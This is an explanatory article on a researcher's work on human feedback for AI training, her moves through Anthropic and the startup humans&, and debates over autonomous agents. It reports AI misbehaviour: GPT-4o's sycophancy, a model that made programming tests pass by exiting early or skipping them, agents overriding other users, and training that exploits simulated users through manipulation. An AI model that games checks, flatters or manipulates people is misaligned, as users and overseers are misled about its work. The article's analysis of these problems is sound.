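The main tests used pictures of mushrooms with six features, such as colour and smell, each with three possible values. The researchers created six reward functions. Two depended on all six features, two on only three, and two on only one. A program simulated a person who answered every question perfectly. The researchers then measured how much probability each reward model gave to the truly best mushroom.

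The full method reached accurate rewards after fewer comparisons than ordinary RLHF, which did worst. Removing either the feature questions or the pragmatic step made the method slightly worse. As expected, the advantage was largest when few features mattered. The paper shows these results as learning curves, and its text doesn't quantify the reduction in comparisons. Fewer comparisons also don't necessarily mean fewer answers, since under the full method people may be asked for six feature judgements and a description on top of each choice.

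A second test used descriptions of flight preferences written by real people, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 identified which of eight features mattered in each description. Across 20 reward functions, the method again beat ordinary RLHF, so it can cope with somewhat messy language.

Finally, 36 online workers, split evenly into three groups, each answered 30 mushroom questions. The full method again learned the most accurate rewards. The group that used it didn't report significantly more frustration than the ordinary RLHF group (p = 0.19) or take significantly longer (p = 0.41). The group that answered feature questions without giving a description was slower (p = 0.03) and more frustrated (p = 0.01).

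The findings on effort are weak. The full method includes everything the feature-only group did and adds a description, so it is odd that only the shorter task seemed burdensome. Peng and colleagues suggest that describing what matters feels more natural. But with 12 people per group, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the study could miss a real increase in effort. The reported tests also have 11 degrees of freedom, whereas comparing two separate groups of 12 would normally give 22.

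More importantly, the researchers gave participants a reward function and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score. The study shows that people can explain a preference they have just been given, but it doesn't establish whether they can explain their own. The 2019 hiring study gives some reason to doubt that they can, since participants' stated reasons often didn't match their picks.

The method has not solved the problem for chatbots. Swapping the colours of two mushrooms is easy, but Peng and colleagues point out that swapping the toxicity of two pieces of text may be hard. Some preferences don't break down into features. For example, someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size. By 2026, Bobu was turning people's spatial descriptions into probability distributions over 3D space for robots.

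### Peng's own statements

Peng has made few statements on her own about the limits of human feedback. The clearest is in her master's thesis, *Leveraging Humans to Detect and Fix Representation Misalignment* (Peng, 2023), where she argues that "human users will be the ultimate evaluator of system performance in the world" and that developers should therefore have users help correct a robot's representation before the robot learns the task. The thesis is about robots and doesn't assess RLHF for language models.

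That position is more optimistic about human judges than the survey she co-authored later that year. The two are compatible because they concern very different tasks. A user knows whether the robot brought the right mug, but the hardest problems in the survey arise when people can't tell whether a system has done its task correctly.

### What happened to these problems after 2023

RLHF remained in wide use. In a 2026 conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Almeida described it as practically universal among heavily used language models.

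Sycophancy also persisted. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users in small-scale trials had liked the new version. Casper and colleagues had warned that if human approval is both the training signal and the test, the test will tend to miss what training got wrong. But the case supports the view that sycophancy is partly tractable, since OpenAI could trace it to particular changes and undo them.

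The biggest change in dealing with reward hacking was to stop using a reward model where a computer can check the answer. In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the reward model as "just a vibe check" in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. He wrote that models quickly learn to game it, and that nobody had yet convincingly shown large-scale reinforcement learning with real rewards in an open domain. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1-Zero, a model trained by automatically checking its answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and programming. Its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. DeepSeek said it had avoided neural reward models partly because of reward hacking.

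That eased two of the survey's problems, the limits of human judges and the gaming of reward models, but only for tasks with checkable answers. It also meant abandoning RLHF as the survey defines it, which is what we would expect of problems the survey calls "fundamental." DeepSeek went back to reward models for general helpfulness in the finished version, R1.

Models can also game automatic checks. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a model in training had learned to make programming tests pass by ending the program early or skipping the tests, without writing working code. The checker accurately measured whether the tests passed, but the developers wanted working software.

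The assumptions about how people choose are also still in dispute. In a May 2025 talk, Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin described the formula linking rewards to choices as effectively a psychological model, and examined what happens when it differs from how people form preferences. Knox also considered the reverse approach of helping people judge in a way that fits the chosen model.

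Defenders of RLHF can accept most of the problems the survey lists. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper that popularised the method, called it a "basic solution" in 2023, meant to make it easier to work on harder alignment problems. On this view, the survey's objections are reasons not to rely on RLHF alone, which Casper and colleagues also oppose. They also acknowledge that judging behaviour is often easier than demonstrating it, and that learned rewards can be harder to game than hand-written formulas.

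Another response is to replace human judges with AI models, which makes feedback much cheaper. Casper and colleagues answer that someone must first make sure the judging model is aligned, and that training it depends on human data.

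## Anthropic, humans& and public views on autonomous AI, up to 2026

Peng joined Anthropic in May 2024, moving from studying how human judgements shape AI systems to helping build one that a great many people use. Far less is public about this work than about her research. The available accounts are a sentence or two long, and they describe different jobs.

Press reports say Peng worked on reinforcement learning and post-training for Claude models from 3.5 to 4.5. Post-training is the stage after a language model has learned to predict text, when developers shape how it behaves, partly with RLHF. Her MATS biography describes her as leading national security safety evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for example with a biological weapon. Telecomlive's *An AI startup says it wants to empower workers, not replace them*, which reproduces the opening of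 a New York Times article, says she was on a team that tried to keep Anthropic's technology from telling lies or damaging users' mental health.

All of this could be true, at different times or as parts of one broad job, since post-training affects both a chatbot's honesty and how it responds to a distressed user. But none of it shows which methods she designed or what she found, so there is no good basis for crediting her with any particular feature of Claude. Alwin Peng, who is named in some of Anthropic's safety papers, is a different person.

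### Why Peng left Anthropic

Peng explained why she left Anthropic in Cade Metz's January 2026 New York Times profile of humans&, *An A.I. Start-Up Says It Wants to Empower Workers, Not Replace Them*. She said that Anthropic was training its model to work autonomously and loved to highlight how the model had worked alone for eight, 24 or 50 hours. "That was never my motivation. I think of machines and humans as complementary," she said, as quoted by Landymore in *Grinning Wolf Tells Little Red Riding Hood That Her Safety Is His Top Priority*.

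The Times article opens with a stronger claim, in Metz's words rather than Peng's, that she came to see Anthropic as trying to build technology that would systematically replace people at work. In her quoted words, Peng objects to what Anthropic trained its models to do and what it advertised, but she doesn't accuse the company of wanting people to lose their jobs.

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it advertised that the model had stayed focused on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. Running time is a poor measure of ability, though, because a slow model can spend longer on an easy task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a model can complete.

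Neither measure shows whether people and machines are complementary. In economics, two things are complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less needed. An engineer who can give an agent five tedious jobs overnight may become more valuable to an employer, because someone has to choose the jobs and check the results. If the agent can do that too, the employer needs fewer engineers.

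### Anthropic's case for autonomous work

Anthropic's staff mostly present agents as a way to free people from tedious work and let them do things they couldn't before. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its engineers, held 53 interviews and studied how they used Claude Code, its programming agent. According to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, engineers said they got more done and succeeded at tasks outside their usual expertise. They could fully delegate up to 20% of their work, mainly the tedious parts.

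At that point engineers were still involved in most of the work, which looks more complementary than Peng's description of Anthropic suggests. But these were employees assessing their own company's product, and the models have improved a lot since. The engineers also had worries, and the headline quotes one of them: "I'm coming to work to put myself out of a job".

In January 2026 Anthropic extended the approach to people who don't program. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's new product, Cowork, can open files, control a browser and operate other applications, whereas the company's earlier general-purpose tools mainly gave advice. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said his team had built Cowork in about a week and a half, largely by using Claude Code. This is a good example of agents making a small team more productive, but it doesn't show whether such a company will hire more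 or fewer people.

In an interview with the technology newsletter Platformer, Cherny accepted that companies may hire fewer engineers of today's kind, but predicted 100 times as many "engineers" overall, counting everyone who writes code or uses agents to write it. Under that definition, a shop owner who asks an agent for a booking page would count, so the forecast could come true even if many professional programmers lost their jobs.

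Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more pessimistic. In 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Landymore presents this as a definite prediction of "over half" and uses it to explain Peng's disagreement with the company. Amodei's warning does show that Anthropic's leadership took replacement seriously as a likely effect, which is different from aiming for it.

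### The argument for keeping people involved

Peng's quoted remarks are short. One of her former colleagues, a researcher who joined humans& in November 2025, makes a fuller argument in the post *On joining humans&*, while stressing that the views are personal. The researcher accepts that unsupervised work may be fine when someone can specify a task completely, but argues that people often don't know what they want at the start of a project and find out by trying things and revising them.

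For example, someone might ask an agent to plan a conference without having decided whether it is for researchers or customers. An agent that assumes researchers and works alone for eight hours will deliver a detailed plan for what may be the wrong event. Asking at the start would have taken a minute. If the person notices the problem immediately, the loss is small, because the agent can start again. The mistake is much worse if it is hard to spot, like the critical errors that people missed when checking summaries in one of the studies in the RLHF survey. The case for involving people early is therefore strongest when they would struggle to judge the finished work.

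The post also argues that people find meaning in having control over their lives, and that they lose something when they outsource their thinking. It contrasts two 2,000-word blog posts, one generated from a two-sentence prompt and the other from a 20-minute recording of the writer thinking aloud. It also argues for using AI to tutor students rather than to write their essays.

Better models would weaken the argument about misunderstood goals. An agent that reliably asked the right questions would remove much of that worry, and it could still work alone for the rest of the day. The argument about meaning would remain, and may become stronger, because people would have more reason to hand over work they value doing.

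### The humans& programme

Peng founded humans& with four others, including Eric Zelikman and Yuchen He, who had worked on the chatbot Grok at xAI, and Georges Harik, Google's seventh employee. Investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos put in $480 million at a valuation of $4.48 billion. The founders talked about building collaboration software similar to an instant messaging app, but with AI. Zelikman told the Times that the current question-and-answer approach would not lead to an AI that helps people do more together.

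Peng claimed that the company's vision would not "simply fall out of scaling up training", meaning that training larger models for longer would not be enough to make them good at working with people. The venture fund F4 Fund lists the company's research areas as long-horizon and multi-agent reinforcement learning, memory, and user understanding.

Long-horizon reinforcement learning rewards a model for outcomes over many steps. Felicis, one of the company's investors, says current models are stuck in "short-term learning loops" and learn to pursue the most immediate "right" outcome. This could matter when a request is ambiguous. Suppose a chatbot can guess the right answer to such a request 60% of the time. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, so guessing earns 0.6 on average. Asking a clarifying question earns only 0.1, because it doesn't answer the request, but the chatbot's next answer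 is right 95% of the time.

If training scores each reply separately, guessing wins by 0.6 to 0.1. Long-horizon training instead maximises the total over the conversation:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first reply, r₂ for the second and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. With γ = 0.9, asking is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.955, so the chatbot learns to ask. With γ = 0.5, asking is worth 0.575, and it goes back to guessing.

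Felicis, an investor in humans&, exaggerates the contrast between the company and its competitors. A model that programs alone for 30 hours also has to act over a long horizon, and Scale Venture Partners, another investor, credits Zelikman himself with developing the reinforcement learning recipe for agents in Grok 4. The reward would set humans& apart. For a programming agent, the reward can come from a test of the finished code. *On joining humans&* proposes asking whether the AI helped people achieve their stated goals, and whether they feel good about it days later.

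Such a reward would discourage some kinds of sycophancy, since flattery that pleases someone now may not seem helpful next week. According to the post, however, it is also much harder to optimise. If a project takes 200 messages and gets one rating at the end, the rating doesn't show which messages helped, so a developer needs many projects to find out. People can also be wrong about what helped them, even days later.

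In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in the same environment, and the best action for each depends on what the others do. A model that helps a group must also handle members who want different things. Suppose three colleagues are choosing a meeting day. Monday is perfect for two and useless for the third, so their satisfaction scores are 1, 1 and 0. Tuesday is tolerable for everyone, at 0.6 each. A model rewarded for total satisfaction picks Monday, which totals 2 against Tuesday's 1.8, while a model rewarded for the satisfaction of the least happy person picks Tuesday.

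Scale Venture Partners says that humans& trains its models to clarify what people want, propose plans and help people negotiate such tradeoffs. Someone still has to choose the rule for settling those tradeoffs. *On joining humans&* criticises current training for assuming there is always a correct answer, and suggests that AI could help groups reach consensus or bridge divides. This goal is attractive but leaves open what a model should do when no consensus exists. The RLHF survey raised the same problem about using one reward function for a diverse society.

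Memory lets a model carry what it learns about a person or project from one conversation to the next. User understanding means working out what people want from incomplete evidence, which was also the problem in Peng's robot research. It is unknown whether humans& used any of her earlier methods.

### Doubts about the company

Landymore suspects that the founders are selling "a more humane message", sincerely or not, to people tired of hearing that AI will take their jobs. His evidence is mostly about their previous employers, which is a weak basis for judging their motives. The article also quotes Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who has long argued for human-centred AI and who welcomed designers' growing interest in it as a return to "ensuring human control". Shneiderman was supporting the approach, not this company's product. Human control also falls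 short of what Peng wants, since a manager can fully control agents that have replaced the rest of the team.

The commercial objection is more serious. Roko's Basilisk, an AI newsletter, asked whether businesses would adopt a new platform or wait for similar features in tools they already pay for, as Google, Salesforce and Slack were adding agents to their products. By November 2026, Slack had added agents to shared team channels, and OpenAI had given each person an agent in a space shared with teammates. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues describe both in *Worse Together* (2026), a study from an Anthropic fellowship programme.

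Their results lend some support to Peng's claim about scaling. They tested leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on everyday tasks in which several users had to share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four test environments, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Depending on the model and task, agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

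So models with extensive general training were still poor at coordinating on behalf of a group. But appointing a team leader and stating priorities clearly helped agents share a budget. Making agents read their messages before placing a food order fixed more failed orders than rerunning them did. Neither change requires the new kind of training that humans& proposed, and an established company could add both to an existing product. The study also can't show whether larger models will coordinate better.

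### Training against simulated people

Feedback that takes days to arrive is too slow for reinforcement learning, which needs a huge number of attempts. Developers therefore usually have a language model play the user. They give this simulator a goal that the assistant can't see, such as booking a cheap flight with enough legroom for a bad knee. The assistant talks to the simulator, a program or another model scores the outcome, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. This process can run thousands of times without people. According to Scale Venture Partners, Zelikman's early work on training language models as user simulators directly informs how humans& approaches long conversations.

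The simulator replaces the person during training, so its flaws matter in much the same way as a reward model's. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, a post by researchers who have built such systems, warns that training will exploit anything unrealistic about the simulated user. If a manipulative prompt can make the simulator cooperate, a large enough training run will find it, even though real people wouldn't react that way. Using an ordinary assistant model as the user doesn't solve this, because the assistant being trained learns narrow ways of collaborating with other models and does badly with people.

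As a hypothetical example, a pushy assistant might satisfy 95% of simulated users but only 50% of real ones, while a patient assistant satisfies 80% of both. Training with the simulator would favor the pushy assistant, which would also score higher in a test with the same simulator, even though it satisfies fewer real users.

A simulator can also make the task too easy. Real users usually reveal what they want gradually and in their own words. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) introduced UserLM-8b, a model meant to behave more like real users. In one of the paper's examples, it paraphrased the user's intent correctly, but the assistant failed the task. An assistant's score therefore depends partly on which person or model plays the user.

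Peng left humans& before the company released the models discussed here. She left on July 29, 2026, according to a news aggregator that cited her post on X. Her reason for leaving and her present work are unconfirmed. humans& released Ampersand v0.1 on October 20, and has also released an assistant called Boba and a model called Ampersand Tutor. She may have contributed to research behind them, but there is no public evidence that she did, so they shouldn't be credited to her.

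The company tested these models with simulated users, so its results are only as informative as the simulation is realistic. They can show that a model has learned to handle long conversations of the kind it practised, but not that people get more done together or feel better about their work, which was the company's aim. Tutoring is especially hard to test this way because a language model playing a student usually knows the material already and may give the right answer even after a bad explanation. Testing real students a week after the lesson would reveal much more.
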